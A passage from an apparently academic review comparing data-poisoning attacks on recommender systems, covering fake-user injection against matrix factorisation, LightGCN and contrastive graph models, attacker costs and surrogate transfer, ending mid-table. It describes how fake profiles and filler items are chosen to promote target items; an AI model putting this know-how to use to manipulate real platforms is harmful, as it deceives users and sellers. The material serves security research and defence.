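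Their second change was to optimise the fake users for only some of the genuine ones. An influence function estimates how a model's predictions would change without a given rating, and does so without retraining the model. If user k's rating of item j disappeared, user o's predicted rating of the target t would change by roughly

(1/number of ratings) × ∇r̂(o, t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(k, j)

Here ∇ℓ(k, j) measures how strongly the deleted rating pulled on the vectors, H⁻¹ uses the curvature of the loss to convert that pull into a shift in the vectors, and ∇r̂(o, t) converts the shift into a change in the prediction. Fang and colleagues sum the absolute changes over all users o, then over all of k's ratings, to get user k's influence on the target. The attack uses the 400 users with the most influence.

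They prove that picking these users one at a time achieves at least 63% of the largest possible influence. But they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so taking the top 400 users gives the exact maximum and the guarantee is unnecessary. It is less clear why the attack should focus on these users, since the absolute values make a user whose ratings lower the target's score count as much as one whose ratings raise it. The evidence for choosing them comes mainly from the experiments.

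Those experiments used data from 8,844 users of Amazon's digital music shop and 11,534 Yelp users, with vectors of 64 numbers and 20 fillers per fake user. The table gives the hit ratio for lists of ten, averaged over ten random targets. "Weighted users" is a variant that keeps all users but gives influential ones more weight.

| | Music, 0.3% | Music, 1% | Music, 5% | Yelp, 0.3% | Yelp, 1% | Yelp, 5% |
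|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Li and colleagues' gradient ascent | 0.0107 | 0.1803 | 0.5702 | 0.0224 | 0.4162 | 0.6442 |
| Ranking loss, all users | 0.0498 | 0.2492 | 0.5832 | 0.0619 | 0.4323 | 0.6806 |
| Ranking loss, 400 random users | 0.0141 | 0.2054 | 0.5653 | 0.0258 | 0.4173 | 0.6532 |
| Ranking loss, 400 influential users | 0.0543 | 0.2567 | 0.6021 | 0.0643 | 0.4415 | 0.6813 |
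| Ranking loss, weighted users | 0.0652 | 0.2436 | 0.6087 | 0.0698 | 0.4498 | 0.6924 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ranking loss. With 0.3% fake users on the music data, it raises the hit ratio from 1.1% to 5.0%, and selecting influential users adds another half a percentage point. At every attack size tested, selecting influential users gains at most two points over using everyone, and with 0.5% fake users on Yelp it does slightly worse. Fang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between targets, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Selecting 400 users at random does clearly worse than both using everyone and selecting by influence, so influence at least identifies better users than random selection does.

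They also applied the selection to their 2018 attack on random walks, using the same two data sets. The selection improved the attack by at most 1.6 points and weakened it slightly in two of ten comparisons.

The better objective helps most when the attacker has few accounts. At an attack size of 5%, the older attack comes within four points of the new one. The one-number example suggests why even a crude attack works so well here. The average item has six ratings in the music data and 20 on Yelp, while a 1% attack adds 88 and 115 top ratings to the target, respectively. This model trains only on known ratings, so the fake users almost entirely determine the target's vector.

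### Exact and approximate gradients

Both attacks simplify the gradient by holding every user vector fixed, including those of the fake users. In reality, changing a filler rating changes the fake user's vector, which changes the direction in which that user's top rating moves the target's vector. The simplified gradient omits this effect because, with the user vectors fixed, the target's vector depends only on the ratings given to the target.

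When the goal is only promotion, Li and colleagues' gradient is therefore zero for every filler rating, so the fillers keep their random starting values. In the 2020 attack, the gradient can favour a filler only because rating it changes that filler's own score, and the filler competes for a place on some user's list.

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, identified this as a general weakness of earlier optimised attacks. They wrote the full gradient as two terms:

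∇goal = ∂goal/∂F + (∂goal/∂θ*) × (∂θ*/∂F)

The first is the direct effect of the fake data on the goal, with the learned parameters fixed. The second is the effect through those parameters, which earlier attacks had left out. To compute it, Tang and colleagues use unrolling: they record the vectors after every training step, then work backwards, applying the chain rule at each step. The extra time and memory grow with the number of steps, so on large models the attacker can unroll only the last few.

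The first test of this attack used artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items. Unrolling all 100 training steps gave a hit ratio of 0.568 for lists of ten, and unrolling only the last five gave 0.368. The attack hardly changed how well the model recommended other items, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would not have noticed it.

The evidence on real data is less clear. Tang and colleagues added 131 fake users to Gowalla, a record of 13,100 people's check-ins at 14,000 venues, and targeted five popular venues. An attack that unrolled a tenth of a WRMF model's training steps beat the fixed-vector version against most of the recommenders they tried. However, the two versions also trained their models by different methods, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference.

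Tang and colleagues also designed attacks on an autoencoder that reconstructs items' columns instead of people's records. Unrolling more steps strengthened the attack on the artificial data but not on Gowalla. Even on the artificial data, the exact gradient did not give the best attack, which they attribute to the problem's many local minima. A slightly wrong gradient can carry the search past a poor minimum. So the shortcut probably weakened attacks on matrix factorisation, but a more exact gradient doesn't always give a stronger attack.

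### Unpopular items with implicit data

Tang and colleagues repeated the Gowalla attack for targets of different popularity and found that obscure items were not the easiest to promote, contrary to what the formula for a single rating suggests. The table shows how often at least one of five targets appeared in lists of 50 items from a WRMF model.

| Popularity of the targets | No attack | Attack | Gain in percentage points |
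|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of items | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 3.9 |
| Next 20% | 0.0345 | 0.0590 | 2.5 |
| Next 25% | 0.0070 | 0.0287 | 2.2 |
| Bottom half | 0.0005 | 0.0183 | 1.8 |

The least popular targets had the largest relative gain, about 37 times, but reached the fewest additional people. Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items start further from most users in the learned vector space.

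WRMF's treatment of blanks offers a second explanation. Every user who has not chosen an item contributes a zero, so even an item with one click has thousands of records limiting how far its vector moves. The one-number example can be repeated with 13,000 users, a weight of 20 for clicks and a weight of 1 for blanks, as in the artificial data. Two fake clicks then move an item with one genuine click by 0.0031, and an item with 100 genuine clicks by 0.0023. The obscure item moves 1.3 times as far as the popular one, compared with more than 20 times as far with ratings, and it still has much further to go before it enters anyone's list.

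This may also explain why later results on WRMF are much weaker than those of Fang and colleagues, though no experiment here separates the effect of the blanks from the effect of differences in the data.

### Later attacks on factorisation models

In 2026, Xie and colleagues compared ten years of attacks under the same conditions. They used implicit data, 1% fake users and lists of 20, and counted a hit when a list contained any of five targets. Besides WRMF, they attacked BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking), which trains its vectors so that each person's chosen items score above the others. All the optimised attacks below used WRMF as the surrogate model, so the BPR results also depend on how well the attacks transfer from WRMF to BPR.

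| | MovieLens 1M, WRMF | MovieLens 1M, BPR | Gowalla, WRMF | Gowalla, BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0614 | 0.0294 | 0.0119 | 0.0145 |
| Random | 0.0620 | 0.0296 | 0.0117 | 0.0147 |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | 0.0672 | 0.0298 | 0.0128 | 0.0156 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2020 | 0.0743 | 0.0333 | 0.0135 | 0.0160 |
| Best result with Xie and colleagues' method | 0.0808 | 0.0448 | 0.0163 | 0.0199 |

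The ranking supports Tang and colleagues, whose attack beats the 2016 one in every column, but all the gains are small. On MovieLens, adding 60 fake users puts the five targets together on about 35 more people's lists with the 2016 attack, 78 with the 2020 attack and 117 with the best one, out of 6,014 people. Without an attack, the WRMF hit ratio has a standard deviation of 0.005 over ten runs with different random choices, which is almost as large as the gain from the 2016 attack.

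Several of the newer attacks in this comparison keep the two-level problem but change the goal. DADA gives more weight to people who are easy to influence, provided they come from varied groups, which is similar to selecting influential users. DDSP promotes the target together with items that people already like. On MovieLens, DADA reaches 0.0759 and DDSP 0.0771 against WRMF, little better than the 2020 attack. Xie and colleagues' own method can be added to any of these attacks. It optimises the fake users against a surrogate model altered slightly to weaken the attack as much as possible, and it helps more against BPR than against WRMF.

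*IndirectAD* (2025) also relies on an easier item, which its fake users choose together with the target. These shared choices move the target's vector towards a part of the space where the intended audience already is. At an attack size of 0.05% on the Amazon book data, half the size described earlier, the attack still raised the target's hit ratio on WRMF from zero to 0.38%, probably about four people in the test. Promoting the target directly had no effect.

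## Graph neural network recommenders: links and learned vectors together

A fake user can affect a graph neural network recommender both through links, as in a random walk, and through training, as in matrix factorisation. The model learns a vector for each user and item, as matrix factorisation does, but averages each vector with those of linked users and items before scoring a pair. The usual example is LightGCN, which He, Li and colleagues (2020) derived from an older model, NGCF, by removing almost everything except this averaging. The change raised recall, the share of held-back items that appear in the recommendation lists, by an average of 16.5% over three data sets.

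### Averaging vectors over links

Each user and item starts with a vector of its own, which counts as layer 0. LightGCN computes each further layer from the one before:

e(u, k+1) = Σ e(i, k) / √(n(u) × n(i)), over the items i that user u chose

e(i, k+1) = Σ e(u, k) / √(n(u) × n(i)), over the users u who chose item i

Here n(u) is the number of items u chose and n(i) is the number of users who chose i. Each final vector is the average of the vectors from all layers, including layer 0, and a pair's score is the dot product of the two final vectors. He et al. found that three layers usually work well. With only layer 0, LightGCN is ordinary matrix factorisation with the BPR loss, which *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) confirmed by inspecting the training code.

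In the small data set, one false link spreads T's starting vector to other items. The link between T and the fake user, who chose A, B and T, has a weight of 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.408. In the first layer, T's starting vector enters the fake user's vector with this weight. In the second, it reaches A's vector with a total weight of 0.136 and B's with 0.118. Links work in both directions, so the starting vectors of A and B also reach T's vector with those weights. User 1 chose A and B, so User 1's first-layer vector already contains both starting vectors. Sharing them with T tends to raise User 1's score for T.

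Training also changes the scores, but one can separate out the effect of the links by supposing that all starting vectors have length 1 and are unrelated, so that the product of any two is zero. Random vectors before training are roughly like this. With two layers, user 1's scores are then:

| | C | T |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.040 | 0 |
| One fake user | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Two fake users | 0.023 | 0.027 |

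The attack again needs two fake users. For items that a user has not chosen, these scores are proportional to the earlier three-step walk probabilities divided by the square root of the number of people who chose the item. This division favours targets that few people have chosen, although each fake user adds one to the target's count. A one-layer model would give T a score of zero for user 1, because it uses paths of at most two steps and T is three steps away. Two layers allow paths of up to four steps and three layers up to six, so extra layers let a false link reach more people.

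He and colleagues also worked out how strongly the starting vector of one user, v, enters another user's second-layer vector:

influence of v on u = 1/√(n(u) × n(v)) × Σ 1/n(i), over the items i that both chose

Influence therefore grows with the number of shared items and shrinks as those items become more popular and v more active. An attacker choosing filler items faces the same trade-off as with a random walk. In the example, the fake user's influence on user 1 is 0.238. User 2's influence on user 1 is also 0.238, down from 0.340 before the attack, because the fake user has made A and B more popular.

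Averaging draws items together more than it does users. On the Gowalla dataset, He and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with a version of LightGCN that uses only the second layer. With LightGCN, their measure of the differences between users who share items was 17% lower, and the same measure for items that share users was 52% lower. A target item that shares fake users with well-chosen fillers benefits from this stronger effect on items.

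### The same records in training

LightGCN trains only the starting vectors, by minimising the BPR loss:

loss = −Σ ln σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j)) + λ × Σ ‖starting vector‖²

The first sum runs over users u, items i that they chose and items j that they did not. Each fake user adds terms in which i is the target item.

Suppose training compares T with D for the fake user. In matrix factorisation, that step changes the vectors of T, D and the fake user. In a two-layer LightGCN, the fake user's final vector also contains the starting vectors of A, B and T and of users 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the step changes those as well. It moves user 1's starting vector towards T and away from D, a little over a sixth as far as it moves the fake user's starting vector in that direction. Matrix factorisation would need several steps to pass this influence to user 1, through vectors that both users depend on.

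Averaging can also weaken an attack, because it mixes genuine neighbours' vectors into those of the fake user and the target, leaving the attacker with less control over either. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* uses this mixing to explain why LightGCN gave different results from three other recommenders in tests of fake-user detection. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether averaging helps an attacker overall.

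### An attack made for graph neural networks

*Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks* (Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed for graph neural network recommenders. Later papers call the attack GSPAttack. According to *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024), it builds a surrogate recommender and generates fake users and their records while preserving correlations.

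Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, compared GSPAttack, which is designed for graph propagation, with eight other attacks. They used 1% fake users, each with no more records than the average genuine user, and recommendation lists of 50 items. Against LightGCN, GSPAttack clearly beat the random attack on only one of four data sets, Epinions, where its hit ratio was 0.0093 and the random attack's was 0.0042. On DouBan, a set of Chinese film ratings, the figures were 0.0014 and 0.0010. The two attacks tied at 0.0020 on MovieLens 1M. On Yelp the random attack did better, though neither attack reached one user in 50,000.

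Wang and colleagues were also proposing their own attack, which outperformed GSPAttack in all these tests. For the bandwagon attack on LightGCN with the DouBan data, they report an NDCG (a score that also rewards high positions in the list) nine times as large as the hit ratio, which the usual definitions of the two measures do not allow. Comparing their hit ratios with one another is therefore safer than relying on the absolute values.

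### LightGCN against matrix factorisation

In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues name averaging over neighbours as one of two mechanisms that make graph neural networks more vulnerable to fake profiles. The best test of this comes from the 2026 experiments in which Xie and colleagues attacked BPR and LightGCN with the same fake users. The two models share a loss and differ mainly in the averaging. The set-up is as before, with five randomly drawn targets. SGL and SimGCL are versions of LightGCN with an extra training goal, described below.

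| | MovieLens 1M, no attack | MovieLens 1M, Tang and colleagues | MovieLens 1M, best attack | Gowalla, no attack | Gowalla, Tang and colleagues | Gowalla, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0448 | 0.0145 | 0.0160 | 0.0199 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0663 | 0.0099 | 0.0165 | 0.0214 |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0242 | 0.0097 | 0.0161 | 0.0194 |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0244 | 0.0110 | 0.0144 | 0.0162 |

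On Gowalla, all 15 attacks raised the hit ratio more on LightGCN than on BPR. With 131 fake users, the attack of Tang and colleagues put a target on about 20 more people's lists under BPR and 87 more under LightGCN. The gain under LightGCN was also larger than the gain of 21 people under WRMF, the surrogate the attack was optimised against.

The MovieLens results show the same pattern but are less convincing. The 12 attacks that use optimisation or a neural network all raised the hit ratio more on LightGCN than on BPR, while the three hand-designed attacks had no measurable effect on either model. LightGCN's hit ratio without an attack has a standard deviation of 0.007 over ten runs, about the size of the gain from Tang and colleagues' attack. On Gowalla, the standard deviation is 0.0006. The best attack raised the hit ratio by 2.5 percentage points on LightGCN and 1.5 on BPR, but the relative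 increases were similar, at 59% and 52%.

Wang and colleagues (2023) ran six of their attacks on matrix factorisation, NGCF and LightGCN models, using two datasets, Epinions and DouBan. NGCF had a higher hit ratio than matrix factorisation in ten of the twelve comparisons and the same in two. LightGCN's hit ratio was higher than matrix factorisation's in five of six comparisons on Epinions, but on DouBan it was lower in five and equal in one. The DouBan differences are tiny, at most three users each if the dataset had the 2,831 users listed in a later paper from the same group.

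In both studies, averaging helped the attacker more on the sparser data. The influence formula suggests why. If every user and item has the average number of records and fake users pick their fillers at random, fake users supply about 1% of a genuine user's second-layer vector at an attack size of 1%, on both DouBan and Epinions. On DouBan this comes through some 60 shared items, each contributing about 0.016%. On Epinions there is only one shared item for every two users, but it contributes 2%. The push towards the target is therefore faint for everyone on DouBan but strong for some users on Epinions, and a target needs a strong push to enter a recommendation list.

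A cleaner experiment would change only the number of layers, starting from zero, and retrain on the same poisoned data each time. BPR and LightGCN can also differ in how well their settings suit the data, which affects which items are already near the top of people's lists.

### How contrastive training spreads vectors apart

Mu and colleagues' other mechanism is contrastive learning, an additional goal that many newer graph recommenders train on alongside BPR. The model makes two slightly altered copies of the data or the vectors. SGL, for example, randomly removes users, items or links, while SimGCL adds noise to the vectors. The additional loss, called InfoNCE, is

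−Σ ln [exp(z′(p)·z″(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z′(p)·z″(n)/τ)]

where z′(p) and z″(p) are the vectors of the same user or item p in the two copies, scaled to length 1. The inner sum runs over all users and items n, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close vectors from distant ones. Lowering the loss brings the two versions of p together and pushes p away from everything else.

Wang and colleagues argue that this push makes it easier for an attacker to promote an item. Under BPR alone, training draws users and popular items together because those items appear mostly as chosen items. It pushes unpopular items away from users because they appear mostly as the unchosen half of a comparison, so an attacker must move an unpopular target's vector a long way to bring it near users. InfoNCE breaks up the cluster of users and popular items and spreads all the vectors more evenly, which leaves an unpopular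 target closer to many users.

They also offer a mathematical version of the argument. It concerns the singular values of the matrix of vectors, the quantities that the nuclear norm adds up. They prove that

InfoNCE loss < N × (largest σ′σ″) − Σ σ′σ″ + N ln N

where N is the number of users and items and σ′ and σ″ are the singular values in the two copies. Lowering the right-hand side means shrinking the largest singular value relative to the rest, which spreads the vectors over more directions. Wang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to lowering the loss, but a loss can fall without its upper limit falling, and this limit is very loose. With Epinions' 87,552 users and items and vectors of 64 numbers, it cannot drop below about 120 million, whereas the loss itself is at most about one million when the two copies agree and τ is 1. The measured singular values are better evidence. They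 fall off steeply in LightGCN and more gradually in the contrastive models.

### Testing the contrastive models

Wang and colleagues attacked LightGCN and four contrastive models built on it. Their own attack, CLeaR, assumes the attacker knows the model. It solves the two-level problem both to spread the vectors further apart and to raise the target's rank. The table gives the hit ratio for lists of 50.

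| | DouBan, random | DouBan, GSPAttack | DouBan, CLeaR | Epinions, random | Epinions, GSPAttack | Epinions, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 | 0.0042 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 |
| SSL4Rec | 0.0019 | 0.0163 | 0.0181 | 0.0082 | 0.0465 | 0.0556 |
| SGL | 0.0038 | 0.0047 | 0.0101 | 0.0151 | 0.0222 | 0.0415 |
| SimGCL | 0.0058 | 0.0108 | 0.0159 | 0.0117 | 0.0299 | 0.0342 |
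| XSimGCL | 0.0059 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 | 0.0161 | 0.0458 | 0.0470 |

Every contrastive model is more exposed than LightGCN in every column. Under the random attack, which is the fairest comparison because it isn't designed for any model, the contrastive models' hit ratios are two to six times LightGCN's. Without an attack, their hit ratios were between 0 and 0.0002, so spreading the vectors makes the fake users more effective but does not put the targets on lists by itself. The models' overall accuracy stayed stable under attack, as it had in Tang and colleagues' test on artificial data.

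If spreading the vectors is what helps the attacker, an attack that spreads them further should do better. Wang and colleagues tested this by running CLeaR with each goal separately. On Epinions, spreading alone gave hit ratios of 0.0094 to 0.0245, raising the rank alone gave 0.0219 to 0.0359, and the two together gave 0.0342 to 0.0556. The combination was the strongest on every model and both data sets. But spreading alone beat the random attack on only five of the eight combinations of model and data set, so most of CLeaR's strength comes from promoting the target directly. (For SimGCL on DouBan, the paper gives CLeaR's full result as 0.0159 in one place and 0.0099 in another.)

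Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, repeated the random attack on DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla with a slightly different set of models. The contrastive models again gained more than LightGCN. Gowalla's vectors were more loosely clustered to begin with, so contrastive training changed their arrangement less.

### Popular and unpopular targets

Xie and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. The best attack raised the hit ratio less on SGL and SimGCL than on LightGCN, on both data sets. On MovieLens 1M, SimGCL showed a target to 2.4% of people under the best attack, while LightGCN showed one to 4.2% with no attack. But on a version of the same data, Wang and colleagues' random attack had a hit ratio of 0.0040 on SimGCL and 0.0020 on LightGCN.

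The popularity of the targets probably explains most of the conflict. Xie and colleagues drew their targets at random from all items, so some were already popular enough to appear on people's lists. Contrastive training takes exposure away from popular items, which is why the hit ratio on MovieLens drops from 4.2% to 1.5% before any attack. Wang and colleagues' targets hardly ever appeared without an attack, and such items gain when exposure is spread more widely. Wang and colleagues' hit ratio for LightGCN under the random attack is about a twentieth of Xie and colleagues', even though Wang and colleagues used longer lists. Counting any of five targets as a hit can explain at most a fivefold difference.

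Data preparation adds to the gap. Before drawing targets from Gowalla, Xie and colleagues removed users and places with fewer than 15 records, which left 14,007 places. The 2025 experiments kept 32,495. As a result, many of the obscure places where contrastive training should matter most could not be targets in the 2026 comparison.

The two studies also assumed that the attacker had different knowledge of the recommender. Xie and colleagues computed their attacks, including their version of CLeaR, against WRMF, whereas Wang and colleagues computed CLeaR against each model it was used to attack. That may explain why CLeaR no longer stands out in the 2026 results, but it cannot explain the disagreement over the random attack, which uses no model. Settling that disagreement would require a single experiment that sorts the targets by popularity, as Tang and colleagues did for WRMF, and is run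 with and without the contrastive loss.

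## What an attacker has to know and spend

Every reported hit ratio depends partly on the resources the researchers gave the attacker. A comparison of the recommender families has to account for four of these: accounts or visits, genuine data for designing the false records, knowledge of the algorithm, and computing time.

### Assumed and measured costs

The first table lists what the researchers allowed the attacker, so its entries are assumptions, not measured costs.

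| Recommender attacked | Source | Accounts or visits | Genuine data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbourhood | Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 5 to 48 accounts | All ratings | Known |
| Item-based neighbourhood | Mobasher and colleagues, 2005 | About 9 accounts | Five films that a group likes | Family known |
| Association-rule (co-visits) | Yang and Gong, 2017 | 5,000 simulated co-visits | From exact counts down to public lists | Family known |
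| Random walk | Fang and colleagues, 2018 | 5 to 254 accounts | All ratings | Known |
| Latent-factor | Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020 | 27 to 577 accounts | All ratings | Known |
| Graph neural network | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1% of users | All records | Known |
| Neural network | Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 4 to 302 accounts | All ratings, or 30% | Known, or all but the number of layers |
| Latent-factor and autoencoders | *IndirectAD*, 2025 | 1 to 15 accounts | Half of the users | Unknown |

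Measured costs are much rarer:

| What the researchers did | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Injected co-visits into YouTube for three weeks | About 100,000 visits from one computer | Yang and Gong, 2017 |
| Tested eBay, which favours registered visitors | 10 accounts | Yang and Gong, 2017 |
| Computed 19 fake users for MovieLens 100K | 9 minutes | Chen and colleagues, 2019 |
| Computed 48 fake users for Amazon video | 28 minutes | Chen and colleagues, 2019 |
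| Tested 20,679 books as the trigger item | 3 hours 24 minutes | *IndirectAD*, 2025 |
| Tested only the 500 most popular books | 8 minutes | *IndirectAD*, 2025 |

Chen and colleagues needed about half a minute per fake user on a machine with one graphics card, so computing was no obstacle for them. Computing matters more when the attacker has to train a neural network before adding each fake user. Huang and colleagues did this on a server with four data-centre graphics cards, but on MovieLens 1M, which has a million ratings, they generated fake users five at a time to save time.

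Neither table gives the price of an account. Nearly all these experiments add rows to a data file, so the researchers didn't have to register accounts.

### What a 1% attack amounts to

With the usual ten fillers per fake user, a 1% attack on the two data sets of Fang and colleagues looks like this:

| | MovieLens 100K | Amazon Instant Video |
|---|---|---|
| Fake users | 9 | 51 |
| False ratings | 99 | 561 |
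| False ratings as a share of genuine ones | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Genuine ratings of the average item | 59 | 4.5 |
| False ratings of the target | 9 | 51 |

The two attacks are the same size by the usual measure, but they add very different proportions of false ratings to the target. On MovieLens, the attack increases the number of ratings for an average film by 15%, while on the Amazon data, an average target's false ratings outnumber its genuine ones by eleven to one. Any attack that depends on the target's own ratings therefore has a large advantage on the Amazon data, even before the attacker chooses filler items.

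The number of ratings an attacker needs also depends on how many fillers each fake user has. Chen and colleagues' 2% attack on MovieLens used 19 accounts with 106 fillers each, or about 2,000 ratings in total. That is twice as many accounts as in the 1% attack above, but twenty times as many ratings.

The cost of a record depends on which user actions the recommender counts. A co-visitation attack may need no accounts, while false purchases cost money. If the 561 Amazon records were purchases at a hypothetical ten dollars each, the attack would cost $5,610. A seller promoting their own product would recover much of the money spent on the 51 purchases of that product, but the other 510 payments would go to other sellers.

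### From a test set to a large site

An attack that needs nine accounts in a test set needs many more on a real platform if it has to make up the same percentage of users. *IndirectAD* points out that on a site with a million users, 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500. If each account rated ten filler items and one target, 10,000 accounts would have to supply 110,000 ratings.

Whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage depends on the recommender. WRMF nearly requires one, because every genuine user who has not chosen the target counts as a zero against it. In the earlier example with one-number vectors, an attacker on a site with ten times as many users needs about ten times as many fake clicks to move an obscure item equally far. Apriori's minimum support is also a share of all users.

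An attack on a factorisation model that trains only on known ratings may not need more false ratings on a larger site, because an obscure item can have five ratings on a site of any size. Fifty false ratings could outweigh those five whether the site has five thousand users or a million, although a larger catalogue brings more competition for the ten places on a list. The number of fake visits needed for a co-visitation attack also depends on the visit counts of particular items, not on the size of the site.

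These are deductions from the formulas. The evidence for attacks with very few accounts comes from much smaller data sets. *IndirectAD*, whose largest data set has 31,971 users, warns against reading its results as direct evidence about industrial platforms.

### Using one family's attack on another

Knowing the recommender's algorithm helps an attacker most if an attack designed for one family of recommenders does badly on the others. Fang and colleagues tested this by designing fake users for a random-walk recommender and adding them to the training data of a matrix-factorisation one. The table gives the hit ratio for lists of ten, averaged over ten random targets.

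| | No attack | Random attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1% | 0.0104 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| MovieLens, 5% | 0.0104 | 0.0198 | 0.0226 |
| Amazon video, 0.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0336 | 0.0340 |
| Amazon video, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.4142 | 0.4158 |
| Amazon video, 5% | 0.0001 | 0.5884 | 0.5852 |

On the Amazon data, choosing filler items to suit a random walk gained almost nothing over choosing them at random. With 1% fake users, the graph attack reached about eight more people than the random attack, out of 5,073, and with 5% it reached fewer. On MovieLens with 5% fake users, the graph attack gained the target item about 12 extra viewers, compared with 9 for the random attack.

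With 51 accounts on the Amazon data, both attacks still put the target on more than 40% of lists, whereas the graph attack had reached only 6% of users on the random-walk recommender it was designed for. Fang and colleagues explain that matrix factorisation recommends the target widely because the fake users give it many ratings. The hit ratio rises twelvefold between 25 and 51 accounts, probably because the target's predicted rating rises for most people together and so passes the cutoff of many lists at about the same point.

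Chen and colleagues found much larger differences between attacks. They took the fake users that UNAttack computed for a user-based neighbourhood method and used them against matrix factorisation with the BPR loss and against neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which passes the user and item vectors through a neural network. The table gives the hit ratio for lists of 20 with 1% fake users.

| | No attack | Random attack | UNAttack |
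|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, BPR | 0.0012 | 0.0071 | 0.2266 |
| FilmTrust, NCF | 0.0011 | 0.0098 | 0.2042 |
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.0052 | 0.0128 | 0.0159 |
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0184 |
| Amazon video, BPR | 0.0033 | 0.0874 | 0.3651 |
| Amazon video, NCF | 0.0055 | 0.0157 | 0.2946 |

On the two sparser data sets, UNAttack beat the random attack by a wide margin and did better against BPR than against the neighbourhood method it was designed for. At the same attack size, its hit ratio against the neighbourhood method was 0.0881 on FilmTrust and 0.1304 on the Amazon data. Chen and colleagues suggest that different recommenders learn similar correlations from the same records.

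(One of their results looks like a misprint. The random attack on BPR with the Amazon data falls from 0.0874 at 1% to 0.0132 at 2%, where 0.132 would fit the trend. UNAttack reaches 0.4082 at 2%, so it wins by a factor of at least three on either reading.)

The co-visitation attack, which favours fillers often rated together with the target, appears in both papers. It helps to explain why they disagree, because the choice of fillers mattered for one factorisation model and not for the other. With 1% fake users on the Amazon data, the attack scored 0.4145 against Fang and colleagues' factorisation model, no better than the random attack. Against Chen and colleagues' BPR model it scored 0.2890, more than three times the random attack's result.

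The two models' loss functions probably explain this gap. Standard matrix factorisation fits the known star ratings, so 51 top ratings can raise an obscure item's score for nearly everyone, whichever fillers the fake users rate. Under BPR, training on genuine users who have not chosen the target keeps lowering its score, so the attacker needs fillers that connect it to those users. Preparation of the Amazon data also differed between the two papers, with 5,073 users in one and 2,378 in the other, so the loss functions may not explain the whole gap.

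Huang and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' 2016 factorisation attack on NeuMF, a neural model that combines matrix factorisation with a multilayer network. With 5% fake users on MovieLens 1M, the hit ratio for random targets was 0.0060 under the factorisation attack, 0.0069 under the random attack and 0.0099 under an attack made for the network. On MovieLens 100K, the attack made for the network put unpopular targets on about 19 people's lists, and the factorisation attack put them on three. These results are weak evidence that the factorisation attack fails to transfer, because its fillers stay random when promotion is its only goal, which leaves little to transfer.

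The claim that each family needs its own attack holds best on dense data, where most fake users are too weak to change a recommendation list. On MovieLens with 2% fake users, UNAttack's hit ratio was 16 times the random attack's on the neighbourhood method but only 1.4 times on BPR. The claim also holds when the recommenders use different records, since anonymous page views, for example, don't affect a matrix of ratings. It fails on sparse data when the false ratings greatly outnumber the target's genuine ones and the model fits only known ratings, because almost any fillers work. It can also fail where the choice of fillers matters, as UNAttack's results on BPR and NCF show.

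### Surrogate models in place of the real algorithm

An attacker who does not know the algorithm can exploit this overlap by training a surrogate. This is easiest when the surrogate is the same type of model as the target and differs only in its details. Huang and colleagues tested this case by keeping the same fake users and changing the number of layers in the network under attack. With 5% fake users on MovieLens 100K, the hit ratio for random targets was 0.0150, compared with 0.0151 for the original network. For unpopular targets it fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141, which was still four times the best result of the older attacks. But with only seven fake users on a music data set, their attack did slightly worse than the random attack on random targets.

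*IndirectAD* uses a surrogate from a different family. The attacker trains WRMF on half of the users and attacks recommenders trained on all of them, including two autoencoders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. On data from Steam, a shop for computer games, the reported percentages are all multiples of about 0.118%, which suggests a test group of 847 people. Converted to people, the results are:

| Steam data | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
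|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 fake users | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 fake users | 7 | 8 | 8 |

With 15 fake users, the attack transferred completely. With seven, it worked best when the attacker had guessed the model correctly, though the difference was only five or six people and could be chance. On Amazon's arts and crafts data, the smaller attack worked better on Mult-VAE than on WRMF (0.17% versus 0.03%). Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with more fake accounts in their 2026 comparison, where fake users computed against WRMF often worked better on LightGCN than on WRMF.

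A surrogate model removes the need to know the target's algorithm, but not the need for data. Every surrogate here was trained on records from the target site. *IndirectAD* predicts that attacks would transfer less well if the attacker had only data from an unrelated site, but does not test this.

### Partial and crawled data

To measure how much data helps an attacker, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker either 30% of everyone's ratings or all the ratings of 30% of users, then tested the attacks on a recommender trained on all the ratings. They used MovieLens 1M, random targets and 302 fake accounts, equal to 5% of the real users. Without an attack, the hit ratio was 0.0017.

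| Attack | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
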